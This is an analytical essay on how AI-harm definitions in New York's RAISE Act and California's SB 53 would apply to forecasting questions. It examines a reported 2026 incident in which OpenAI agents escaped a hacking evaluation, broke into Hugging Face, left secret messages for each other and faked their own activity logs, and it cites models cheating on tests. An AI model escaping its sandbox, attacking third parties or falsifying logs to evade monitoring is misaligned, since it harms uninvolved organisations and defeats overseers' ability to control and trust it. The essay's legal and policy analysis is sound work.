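In a hypothetical case, a criminal gang with little technical skill directs an AI agent, built on a large developer's frontier model, to break into the control system of a city's water utility so that the gang can demand a ransom. The agent gets in and shuts down the pumps. During a heatwave the city has no running water for six days, and 150 people die, most of them in hospitals and nursing homes.

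The attack easily meets the casualty threshold. Nobody used a chemical or biological weapon, so the harm has to qualify under route (b). The condition about human intervention is an immediate obstacle because the gang chose the target and gave the order. If that counts as meaningful intervention, the attack is outside the definition before anyone considers the clause on human actors. If it doesn't count, it is odd to say the gang inflicted the harm. Greater involvement by the gang makes the clause apply more clearly, but it also makes it harder for the harm to qualify under route (b).

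A lawyer could answer that route (b) includes "aiding and abetting", which normally means helping a human criminal. If the criminal's participation always counted as human intervention, those words would cover almost nothing. On this reading, only intervention in the model's own work counts, such as an operator approving each step. The argument is good, but a resolver new to the definition might not think of it, and another might reject it.

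The model's equivalent of intent would also be hard for a resolver to establish. The gang might have told the agent that the utility had hired them to test its defences, and a security consultant who believed that story might have committed no crime. A court could read the instructions and hear experts on whether the story was believable, but a resolver would probably have only a police statement that the gang "used AI".

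If the attack passes these tests, the three conditions on human actors remain.

In a lawsuit over whether the agent was a **substantial factor** in the attack, the developer would have to hand over the account records, and prosecutors might have the gang's computers. Experts could examine whether the gang had failed at similar attacks before it had the agent, and whether cheaper tools would have been enough. A resolver relying on newspapers might find an unnamed investigator saying that the agent "did most of the work" and a company saying that the intruders relied on a well-known weakness in the utility's software. Both statements could be true, but the resolver could still make a reasonable guess, which the other two conditions don't allow.

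Whether the attacker's conduct was foreseeable as a probable consequence depends on how broadly one describes it. With invented numbers, if 500 million people use a model and each independently has a one in 100 million chance of using it to attack a public utility, the chance that at least one does so is over 99%. The chance that a particular gang attacks a particular city is close to zero. A court would look for a sensible level of description, and it could read internal risk assessments and earlier reports of abuse to see what the developer expected. A resolver would have the developer's published safety protocol, which might list attacks on infrastructure among the dangers without indicating how likely the developer thought they were.

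Foreseeability is an especially awkward condition for a forecasting question because a disaster that surprised everyone could fail it, and surprising disasters are the ones people most need to count properly afterwards. Forecasts may even become evidence of foreseeability, since victims' lawyers would certainly cite a public forecast that had put the risk of such an attack at 60%.

The evidence gap is widest on whether the harm was **reasonably preventable**. The act required large developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol while the model was deployed and for five years afterwards, and to record test results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The attorney general could see the protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. The public was entitled only to a version from which the developer had removed trade secrets and anything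 that might endanger public safety. A court might discover that engineers had proposed a filter that would have stopped the agent, and that managers had postponed it to avoid slowing the product down. If the company announced a new safeguard a week after the attack, a resolver would know that something could be done, but not whether it was reasonable to expect it beforehand.

The clause presumes that the harm does not count, so missing evidence favours a no. This rule is clearer than SB 1047's public-information exclusion, which left the burden of proof open. But if 150 people died, the resolver would then record that their deaths were not an AI-related catastrophe because a company's test results were confidential.

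As under SB 53, a court might never rule on whether the event met the definition. The act gave victims no right to sue under it, though families could sue under ordinary law, where a jury would decide whether the developer was negligent or its product defective, without reference to "critical harm". The attorney general could have sued over deployment that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", but that claim would concern the risk at the time of release, and the parties might settle. The developer also had to tell the state within 72 hours of learning of a critical harm and explain why the event qualified. That explanation would be very useful to a resolver, but the act did not require anyone to publish it.

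### Causes and blame

A defender of the legal wording could point out that every question about AI-caused harm needs some causal test. Without one, a bombing would count even if the bomber had only asked a chatbot an idle question. Whatever the wording, the resolver would still have to judge what would have happened without the AI, sometimes with transcripts missing.

This is right, and the substantial-factor condition is a fair attempt at such a test. But the conditions on foreseeability and prevention concern whether the developer deserves blame. Suppose a gang attacked two cities in the same way, using the same model and instructions and killing 150 people in each. In the first case the developer had postponed an obvious safeguard, while in the second the developer had tried every known safeguard and the gang got around them all. Only the first attack could count as critical harm, although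 AI played the same part in both.

Under the prevention condition, fewer harms may count even as the danger rises. If researchers find that nobody can reliably stop a certain kind of misuse, attacks of that kind become more likely, but they would not count because no reasonable precaution could have prevented them. The definition would suit a question about how often developers could have averted a disaster. For a question about harm, it is enough to ask whether the attack would have failed, or done far less damage, without the model.

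### The replacement of the definition

Before signing the bill, Hochul had agreed with legislators to replace this wording. She wrote in her signing memorandum that she was approving the bill "on the basis of this agreement", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she had first proposed substituting the exact wording of California's law, and legislators negotiated some additions. A commentary in the National Law Review analysed the promised version rather than the statute "as literally enacted".

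Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, and it passed the second chamber on 11 March (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Hochul signed it just over a week after the original start date, but the old definition probably had no force in that week. The New York State Assembly's list for March, *New Laws Taking Effect* (2026), includes several acts starting on 19 March but not the RAISE Act. The amending bill, in the version published as the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, scheduled the repeal of the original act's contents for the same day as that act's postponed start.

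Except possibly during that week, New York's original definition of critical harm was never in effect. The text that replaced it adopts California's definition, which describes a risk rather than an event, and has no clause on intervening human actors.

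## California's SB 53, which defines a risk and not an event

New York replaced its own definition with the one in section 22757.11 of SB 53. The new definition is easier to apply than the one in the first RAISE Act because it doesn't require anyone to show that the developer could have prevented the harm. But it defines a "catastrophic risk", which can exist for years without leading to a disaster. A disaster can also come from something that nobody would have called a catastrophic risk beforehand.

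### Eleven conditions

The definition is one long sentence followed by three exclusions. Going by the text in AGORA's copy of the act, an event would have to meet all of these conditions:

1. A risk of the harm existed beforehand, and it was "foreseeable".
2. The risk was also "material", or large enough to matter.
3. It came from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model.
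4. The model was a frontier model.
5. The developer's activity would "materially contribute" to the harm.
6. More than 50 people died or suffered serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion was damaged or lost.
7. The harm arose from "a single incident".
8. In that incident, a frontier model gave "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or it evaded the control of its developer or user; or it acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that was a cyberattack, or that would have been murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.
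9. The risk did not come from model output that was already public in a similar form.
10. The risk did not come from "lawful activity of the federal government".
11. The risk did not come from a combination of the model and other software to which the model made no material contribution.

SB 53's causal wording is weaker than SB 1047's "caused or materially enabled", because something can contribute to a harm without being necessary for it. The clause about other software adds little, since a model that did not materially contribute to a harm would normally fail the causal test.

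SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" a second time in its whistleblower protections, in section 1107 of the Labor Code. The wording there is nearly identical, except that "foundation model" replaces "frontier model". If a frontier developer also released a small model trained with 10^25 operations, and that model gave expert-level help with a nerve agent that killed 80 people, the attack could meet the whistleblower definition but not the main one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of models below the computing threshold among the late changes to the bill. The wider wording may therefore be left over from an earlier draft, or legislators may have wanted to protect employees who raise concerns about any model. A forecasting question that refers only to "catastrophic risk as defined in SB 53" leaves it unclear which definition applies.

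### Foreseeable to whom

If a forecasting question used SB 53's main definition to ask whether a catastrophic risk will arise before 2030, it might resolve yes on the day it opened, because a risk can exist without anyone being harmed. A company's published admission that its newest model could help a skilled group build a chemical weapon and kill hundreds of people might be enough for a yes.

The act's list of critical safety incidents includes "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A question that used this phrase would be about an event, but the harm would count only if it came from a risk that already met the act's definition. After the disaster, the resolver would still have to decide whether that risk had been foreseeable and material beforehand.

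SB 53 does not specify who should have foreseen the risk, by what date or in how much detail. If foreseeing the general kind of harm is enough, the word "foreseeable" excludes almost nothing. The legislature's findings already mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control", which correspond closely to the behaviour listed in condition 8, so almost anything that meets condition 8 would be foreseeable in this sense.

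A stricter reading could exclude a real catastrophe. Suppose an AI agent assigned to buy computing time cheaply discovers that it can bring prices down by knocking other customers offline. One of those customers runs a country's ambulance dispatch system, and ninety people die. The agent carried out a cyberattack without supervision, in one incident, so the case satisfies most of the list. The developer could say that nobody had imagined an agent attacking servers to get a discount, and a critic could reply that every large company's safety plan discusses cyberattacks by agents. Both would be right, so the answer would depend on how broadly the resolver described the attack, as it did under the first RAISE Act.

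The word "material" causes a different problem, because a disaster is itself evidence about how large the risk was. Suppose half the experts had put the annual chance of a disaster at 1% and half at 0.01%, and the resolver had given the two views equal weight. If the disaster happens within a year, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) multiplies the odds in favour of the higher figure by 100, so the resolver should now be about 99% confident in it. A resolver who reasons this way would find that most disasters had been material risks, while one who considers only what people knew beforehand could decide either way. Courts usually judge foreseeability by what people could have known at the time, but the act does not make clear whether the size of the risk should be judged the same way.

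People have already argued about foreseeability after an AI incident. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (2026). Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, called it "entirely foreseeable" in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents were escaping their testing environment. The two descriptions can both be true. Bonta sued under unfair-competition and nuisance law, so a ruling on foreseeability would not necessarily settle what "foreseeable" means in SB 53.

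After one attack of a certain kind, similar attacks are much easier to foresee, so the foreseeability condition is most likely to exclude the first disaster of a new kind. That makes sense in a law that requires companies to plan, since they cannot plan for a danger that nobody could have anticipated.

### A supervised system that makes a mistake

A hospital group uses a frontier model to set drug doses in intensive care, and pharmacists review its orders. One night a software update changes the units the infusion pumps use to report flow. The model misinterprets the readings, the pharmacists do not notice, and 200 patients die before morning.

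The harm is four times the casualty threshold, and a resolver might accept that it was one incident. But the model didn't help with a weapon, and it didn't evade anyone's control, since it was doing its assigned job, though badly. The only remaining criterion is unsupervised conduct that would be a crime. The pharmacists were supervising, and misreading a pump is neither murder nor assault. If they had to approve 3,000 orders a shift, a lawyer could argue that their supervision wasn't "meaningful", but the deaths still wouldn't count because nobody intended or knowingly risked them.

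SB 53's list of crimes is narrower than the first RAISE Act's, which covered recklessness and gross negligence generally. It omits arson and manslaughter, the usual charge for many reckless or grossly negligent killings. If a model with authorised access to an unoccupied fuel depot's controls deliberately started a fire that destroyed $3 billion of property, a resolver would have to decide whether that counted as a cyberattack, a term the act does not define.

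The legislature wrote in its findings that catastrophic risks could come from "both malicious uses and malfunctions". The committee also warned in its analysis that widespread use of a few models could leave "critical sectors such as healthcare and finance" open to systemic failures if one of those models had a flaw. Yet the definition covers no malfunctions except a model evading control.

The committee's analysis suggests why. An expert group convened by Newsom had recommended focusing on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what already exists, as SB 1047's public-information exclusion did. The committee reasoned that each kind of behaviour on the list would once have required expert-level knowledge. Hospital software has made fatal mistakes before, and hospitals and their suppliers already answer to other regulators and can be sued. Marginal risk is a fair basis for deciding what a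 new law should add.

In his veto message for SB 1047, which the committee reproduces, Newsom had made a related complaint that the bill did not consider whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" or involved "critical decision-making". An intensive care unit is a high-risk environment where staff make critical decisions, but the definition he signed a year later does not cover the worst accident that could happen there.

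### Harm spread over many incidents

Number the incidents in a year 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write *c*ᵢ for the number of people killed or seriously injured in incident *i*. SB 53's casualty threshold requires

max(*c*₁, *c*₂, …) > 50,

while a question about the total harm would look at the sum *c*₁ + *c*₂ + …. The two can differ enormously. If a chatbot has 500 million users and gives fatally wrong medical advice to one in a million of them each year, 500 people die annually, but no single incident kills more than one.

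Bad medical advice would also fail condition 8, since it is not one of the listed crimes. Fraud is a better test of the single-incident rule, because theft by false pretence is on the list. Suppose a criminal sets up agents that phone people, pose as their banks and persuade them to transfer money, with nobody supervising the calls. The agents take an average of $5,000 from each of 400,000 people, or $2 billion in total, which is twice the threshold. The question could resolve yes if the whole campaign is one incident, but it resolves no if each call is a separate incident, because no single loss would be close to the threshold.

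The act does not define "incident". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers went to court over a similar word, disputing whether two planes hitting two towers were one "occurrence" or two. Juries reached different answers for different insurers, whose policies had different wording. A resolver deciding whether 400,000 phone calls were one incident would have less guidance, and could reasonably consider whether one person planned them, whether the same software made them, or how long they lasted.

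There is a good case for SB 53's single-incident rule. Reports under the act go to the Office of Emergency Services, which prepares for disasters and is not the obvious body to monitor slow, scattered harm. A single incident is also much easier to count, because nobody has to estimate how many of several thousand separate deaths would have happened without the chatbot. A question author might keep the rule for that reason alone, but it could leave out a lot of harm. Reuters reported that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. If such claims proved true of a thousand people, most of the harm would probably still have happened in separate incidents, each affecting one or a few people.

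### Lawful federal activity

Suppose a US intelligence agency gives an AI agent built on a frontier model standing permission to disrupt a hostile state's electricity network. The agent picks its own targets without human review and shuts down a regional grid in winter, killing sixty people.

If a US federal agency used an unsupervised model to carry out a cyberattack that killed more than 50 people in one incident, the attack could meet every other condition in the definition, but it wouldn't count if the operation was lawful. This exclusion covers only the US federal government, so it wouldn't apply to a British agency that did the same thing. The act doesn't specify whether "lawful" refers to American law alone or includes international law. The government would probably classify the legal opinion that authorised the operation, so a resolver would have only a press statement that everything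 was legal.

Legislators added this exclusion late, along with the one for lost share value, among changes that the committee attributes to opposition concerns. The exclusion would make sense even without opposition, because a state has little constitutional power to regulate federal operations. The act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract with a frontier developer, or where federal law overrides it. These limits affect the act's duties and probably not its definitions, but a question about whether SB 53 "covers" an event could make them relevant, and the resolver might then need to read a confidential defence contract.

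### Which losses count towards $1 billion

SB 53 counts "damage to, or loss of, property", whether tangible or intangible. A separate section excludes "loss of value of equity". Suppose a model acting on its own attacks a payments company. Repairs and stolen funds total $300 million, shops that can't take payments lose $1.5 billion in sales, and the company's market value falls by $8 billion.

The $8 billion fall in share value doesn't count under SB 53, and a forecasting question about harm could sensibly adopt the same rule. Share prices fall partly because investors expect repair bills and lost income, so adding the fall to those losses counts some of the damage twice. Share prices can also fall on a rumour and recover within a week.

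It is hard to say whether the lost sales count, and the answer decides whether the total is $300 million or $1.8 billion. A lawyer arguing that they do could point to the words "tangible or intangible" and to the instruction that courts should construe the act "liberally". The lawyer could add that legislators would not have needed to exclude lost share value if financial losses never counted. But sales that a shop never made were never its property. The committee also says the amendment on share value "clarifies" the definition, which suggests that its members thought such losses were already outside it.

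The committee's analysis does not settle whether lost income counts. Its summary of the bill has the enacted wording, but its commentary refers to "damage to rights in money or property", a broader phrase from the first RAISE Act that might be easier to stretch to lost income. The enacted text seems more likely to exclude lost income, so the attack would probably not qualify. Cyberattacks can easily cost more by stopping business than by damaging property, so a question with a billion-dollar threshold should specify whether lost income counts.

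### The definition in autumn 2026

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk appears to have survived the autumn of 2026 unchanged. California's legislative session ended on 31 August, and Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto the bills passed, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two that he signed, SB 813 and AB 1405. Both deal with the people and organisations that audit AI systems, not with the definition of catastrophic risk.

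On 18 September, in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom ordered a state agency to recommend further changes by mid-November. He asked for advice on widening the definition of critical safety incidents to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including recent ones. The resulting proposals, set out in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include more incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns. Companies would also have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In November these proposals were still advice, and legislators could not introduce new bills until 7 December.

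If the legislature widened the list of reportable incidents, a question about critical safety incidents would probably resolve yes more often, sometimes for escapes that hurt nobody, but the hospital deaths could still fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. The annual review that SB 53 requires from 2027 is unlikely to help either, because it covers the definitions of frontier models and developers but not of catastrophic risk.

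### Copies of the text

Other legislatures have followed California closely. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Some of the copying extends beyond the definitions, as in a separate Illinois bill, SB 3261, which repeats California's finding about smaller companies' models.

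Congress was still debating its own rules in mid-November, when Reuters reported that some members had proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of California's if the federal rules are at least as strict, even if the reports never go to California. A question that relied on California's annual summary could miss incidents that companies had reported only to the federal government.

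Letting a question resolve yes if an event meets the definition in any of the three state laws would do little to reduce the gaps, because the definitions are nearly identical and a disaster that fails one will usually fail the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each definition excludes 60% of AI disasters. If the exclusions were independent, only about 22% of disasters would fall outside all three (0.6³), but with definitions this similar, the share stays close to 60%. New York's act adds especially little because of its territorial limit. Accepting several laws would protect the question if one state repealed its definition, but copying the wording into the criteria and giving its date would provide the same protection.

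## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026, tested against the state laws

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when agents running on them left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI hosting platform. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

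Neither company disputes these facts, but people who know the law still disagree about whether the breach was a "critical safety incident". Only one of the three state laws, SB 53, was in force at the time. The disagreement affects all three because the New York and Illinois laws define the term exactly as SB 53 does, according to the Lawfare article *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

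### The four kinds of incident

AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the breach clearly fails the first three:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results. Nobody was hurt in the breach, so it makes no difference whether anyone touched the weights.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The breach fell far short of the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, since nobody was hurt and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited.
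3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI did lose control of its agents in the everyday sense, but they injured nobody.
4. A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

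The third kind has an odd threshold, because it depends on whether anyone is hurt and has little to do with how badly the company lost control. If the agents had hacked a hospital instead and one patient had broken an arm as a result, OpenAI would probably have had to report it. If they had done $900 million of damage to a company and hurt nobody, the third kind would not have applied, and the damage would have been too small for the second.

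### The dispute over deception

The legal argument is about the fourth kind because it requires no injury or damage. Arnold and Llerena divide this kind into three elements and find some uncertainty in each.

The first element is deception. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which looks like an attempt to fool the company. But deception is hard to define, especially if it depends on an AI agent's intentions. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task. When they wrote in July, public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

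The evidence of deception grew stronger in late August, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, reports that METR found the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is much closer to the ordinary meaning of deception than breaking out of a test environment. A resolver would still have to decide whether the agents faked the logs to subvert OpenAI's monitoring, because the statute's definition requires that purpose.

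Arnold and Llerena think the second element, that the deception happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, is arguably met. OpenAI was running an evaluation at the time, but it measured how well the models could hack in a controlled setting. As far as they knew, it wasn't designed to test whether the models would deceive OpenAI, and nobody expected an attack on a real company.

They consider the third element the hardest to satisfy. Models that can hack without human help may well make a catastrophe more likely, but so do most improvements in what models can do. The breach injured nobody and cost relatively little, far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses the statute describes.

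The statute does not specify the baseline from which the risk must have increased, which could be the previous model, the developer's last risk assessment or the public's estimate the day before the attack. The attack may also have revealed that the risk was higher than people had thought without raising it, since the models could presumably hack just as well the day before. A resolver could reasonably say that the attack "demonstrates" increased risk, or that it only corrects an earlier underestimate.

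All of the elements must be met at once, so doubts about each one compound. Suppose a lawyer puts the chance that a court would find the first element met at 60%, the second at 85% and the third at 25%. (These figures are invented, as Arnold and Llerena give no probabilities.) If the three are independent, the chance that the breach qualifies is about 13%. If METR's findings raise the first figure to 90%, the total rises only to about 19%, because the third is still 25%. Even a forecaster who knew in advance exactly what the agents would do could not have answered the question with much confidence.

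### Conflicting readings

Arnold and Llerena conclude that it is "far from clear" whether the breach triggered the duty to report. The public broadcaster KQED was more definite. Its reporter wrote in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

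KQED's account goes further than the statute. The statute's exception for evaluations applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only when the evaluation is designed to elicit "this behavior". That phrase most naturally means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls, which OpenAI was not testing for. KQED would have a better case if the phrase meant getting past security controls in general, since a hacking test with the safety filters switched off invites that.

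At a legislative hearing on 10 August, committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether the state's reporting portal had received anything. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53. He had already told legislators that everything the state knew came from voluntary disclosure. This account comes from CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), an automated transcript that attributes some speeches to the wrong people.

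Snow did not specify which threshold he meant. In her next question, Bauer-Kahan listed several, including computing power, spending, 50 deaths or injuries, and a billion dollars. The first two concern the developer and its model, and the others concern the harm. Mission Local took Snow to mean that the hack itself fell short, which is the likelier reading. None of the thresholds she listed concerns deception, and Snow spoke before METR published its evidence about the logs. His answer is therefore good evidence that the state did not expect a report, but weak evidence that anyone there had applied the fourth definition to the facts.

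The California State Assembly's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), gave legislators a simplified account of the duty. It describes the duty as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Like KQED's summary and Bauer-Kahan's list, it omits the one kind of incident that might have applied. OpenAI's representative, John Lindsay, told the hearing that "loss of control" has both technical and legal meanings and that he could not classify the event until the company had completed its investigation.

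OpenAI did report the breach to the European Union's AI regulator, according to LawAI's commentary *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" did not obviously require this, because the only part that might fit is serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches. So the same event can count under one jurisdiction's rules but not another's, partly because of guidance that is not in the law itself.

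LawAI also questioned whether the unreleased model mainly responsible for the breach was a frontier model at all, because public information does not confirm whether it took more than 10^26 operations to train. If it took fewer, its actions could not be a critical safety incident, even if it deceived OpenAI. A released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved, but a resolver relying on its actions would need to know which model had faked which logs.

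### OpenAI's request to change the law

In a post on 21 August, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the post, which asked the state to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, so that models could not bypass a company's internal controls.

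OpenAI was the first major AI developer to ask for changes to SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The headline slightly simplifies the history, since OpenAI openly opposed SB 1047 but its position on SB 53 is less clear. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company had lobbied against SB 53. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* notes that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom warned about the cost of fragmented regulation but did not name the bill.

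Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, who would find monitoring harder to afford. He added that the protections might still be needed. Both points could be true, but they don't affect how clear OpenAI's wording is. It is mostly clearer than the law's, because a resolver can more easily check whether a model got past a third party's security than whether it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. But OpenAI's wording would probably leave out agents that took over a public website without reaching anything confidential.

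The request came too late for the legislative session, which ended ten days later. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that on 4 September, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws called for an industry agreement on the pace of development that outsiders would verify. Newsom's executive order followed two weeks later, but by mid-November it had led only to recommendations.

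In response to the order, LawAI recommended that California make several events reportable whether or not they cause harm, including an autonomous cyberattack by a model and a model's circumvention of its developer's controls. It prefers these categories because the events are observable, whereas a developer can't be confident whether an incident demonstrates increased catastrophic risk. It also wants the reporting duty to cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, so that nobody has to establish how much computing power went into the model involved. Both changes would help people resolving forecasting questions as much as they would help regulators.

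### Two questions about the same breach

Suppose a forecasting site had published two questions in June 2026:

- Will a critical safety incident, as defined in SB 53, occur by the end of July 2026?
- Will an AI agent break into the systems of an uninvolved company by the end of July 2026?

The second question would have resolved yes by 21 July at the latest, when the developer confirmed what the victim had already announced. The first would probably have resolved no because of Snow's testimony, although a resolver could have declared it ambiguous after reading Arnold and Llerena, and a different resolver might have changed their mind after METR's report. A forecaster who expected the breach and answered 80% to both questions would get a good Brier score of 0.04 on the second and a poor 0.64 on the first if it resolved no.

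An official report would not help with the first question. Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, so OpenAI's deadline would probably have fallen in early August, after the question closed. The report would also have been confidential. Independent evidence is limited too. METR and its partner, Redwood Research, could investigate only because OpenAI gave them access. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited their investigation to 18 days of activity, although the company had noticed irregularities in May, and that they agreed not to examine its safeguards.

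Other break-ins came to light in the following months, and most get different answers from the two questions.

| Incident in 2026 | Critical safety incident? | Break-in at an uninvolved company by the end of July? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, July | Disputed, but a state official suggested not | Yes |
| Anthropic models and three outside organisations, disclosed 30 July | Almost certainly not | Yes |
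| Meta models and an outside organisation, disclosed soon after | Probably not | Yes, if it happened before August |
| Agents hijack a German website, May | Probably not | Probably, if a company owned the site |
| OpenAI agents flood the RubyGems software registry, May | Probably not | Doubtful |
| Breach of an Australian government health portal, June | Probably not | No, because the victim was a government |

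The Anthropic case is the clearest no on the first question. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that an outside evaluator had mistakenly left internet access open, and that the models entered real systems while believing they were still in an exercise. The models did not break out of anything, so it is difficult to say that they deceived Anthropic to subvert its controls. One of them was also not a frontier model. These circumstances do not affect the second question, and they should not if its purpose is to find out whether AI agents are breaking into other people's systems.

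The second question also has problems, but they are easier to fix. "Company" excludes the Australian portal. This looks like an oversight, and changing the word to "organisation" would fix it. In the RubyGems case, agents uploaded hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. Whether that is a break-in depends on whether anyone's credentials were taken and used, and a careful author would say so in the question.

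Dates are more troublesome. The hijacking of the German website happened in May, but the public did not learn about it until Reuters reported it in September. A question about May that closed in June would have wrongly resolved no. Even official documents can give conflicting dates. The California State Assembly's background paper places OpenAI's test in "late July" and then quotes a news report that dates the attack to 9–13 July, so a question with a deadline of 15 July could resolve either way depending on which sentence the resolver read.

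Any count of such incidents also depends on what companies choose to reveal. Shortly after OpenAI's announcement, KQED pointed out that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others had disclosed nothing similar, but that they could still have had incidents. Meta disclosed one within days.

### Why the law sets a high threshold

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". There is a good case for limiting what developers must report. Arnold and Llerena cite an earlier METR finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If developers had to report every attempt by a model to fool its testers, the state would receive a great many reports, almost all of them about harmless behaviour in a laboratory. Some filter is necessary, although requiring materially increased catastrophic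 risk is a crude one.

The threshold was also a compromise needed to get any law passed. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, told KQED that he still thinks SB 53 is strong and that he had worked to produce something the governor would sign. He also told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. The breach was nowhere near that bill's definition of critical harm, so he presumably meant its other provisions. A spokesperson for Newsom said SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. Besides reporting incidents, large frontier developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

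The defence is weaker as an account of what the legislature wanted. One of the findings in AGORA's copy describes incident reporting as a way to monitor AI after deployment, which would justify not covering a breach that happened during testing. But another finding says reporting should help the government respond when frontier models develop advanced capabilities that may threaten the public, which fairly describes the July breach. In the Carnegie report on implementing the law, Ziosi and her co-authors say the law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks, and conclude that California still needs to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. Arnold and Llerena object that developers have to report an incident only if they already know how dangerous it was, although reports are meant to help people find that out.

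If the defenders are right, the legislature never intended the number of critical safety incidents to measure how often AI systems do something alarming, and a forecaster who takes a low probability on the first question as reassurance about rogue agents is misusing the term. The term's meaning may also change. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post about a federal bill called FRONTIER, reports that the bill defines "critical safety incident" by four triggers, three of which require no harm. If Congress passed it, a question that used the phrase without naming a law could resolve yes under the federal definition and no under California's.

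## A catastrophe caused by a foreign or open-weight model

Even after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, outsiders couldn't confirm that the main model involved had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. A resolver would probably have even less information after a disaster involving a foreign company's open-weight model. Yet all five state texts depend on that threshold, and a disaster involving a model below it can fall outside the definition however many people died.

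### An attack on hospitals in three countries

In a hypothetical case, a company outside the United States trains a general-purpose model with 4 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights. The company earns $2 billion a year and has a sales office in New York. A criminal gang runs the model on rented servers and instructs it to extort money from hospitals. The model, working unsupervised, shuts down hospital networks in Brazil, Poland and Japan on the same night, and 300 people die.

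Three variations test the conditions on the model's size, developer and location. In all three, the attack meets every other condition, including the rules on causation, single incidents and human attackers. In the first, an outside group trains the model a little further before the gang uses it. In the second, the model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, but its maker and the maker's affiliates earn only $300 million a year. In the third, the maker has no office, staff or customers in the United States. The third also uses the larger model, because the smaller one would fail the size condition wherever its maker was.

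The table shows whether the 300 deaths would count as critical harm under each law or, under the three later laws, as harm from a catastrophic risk.

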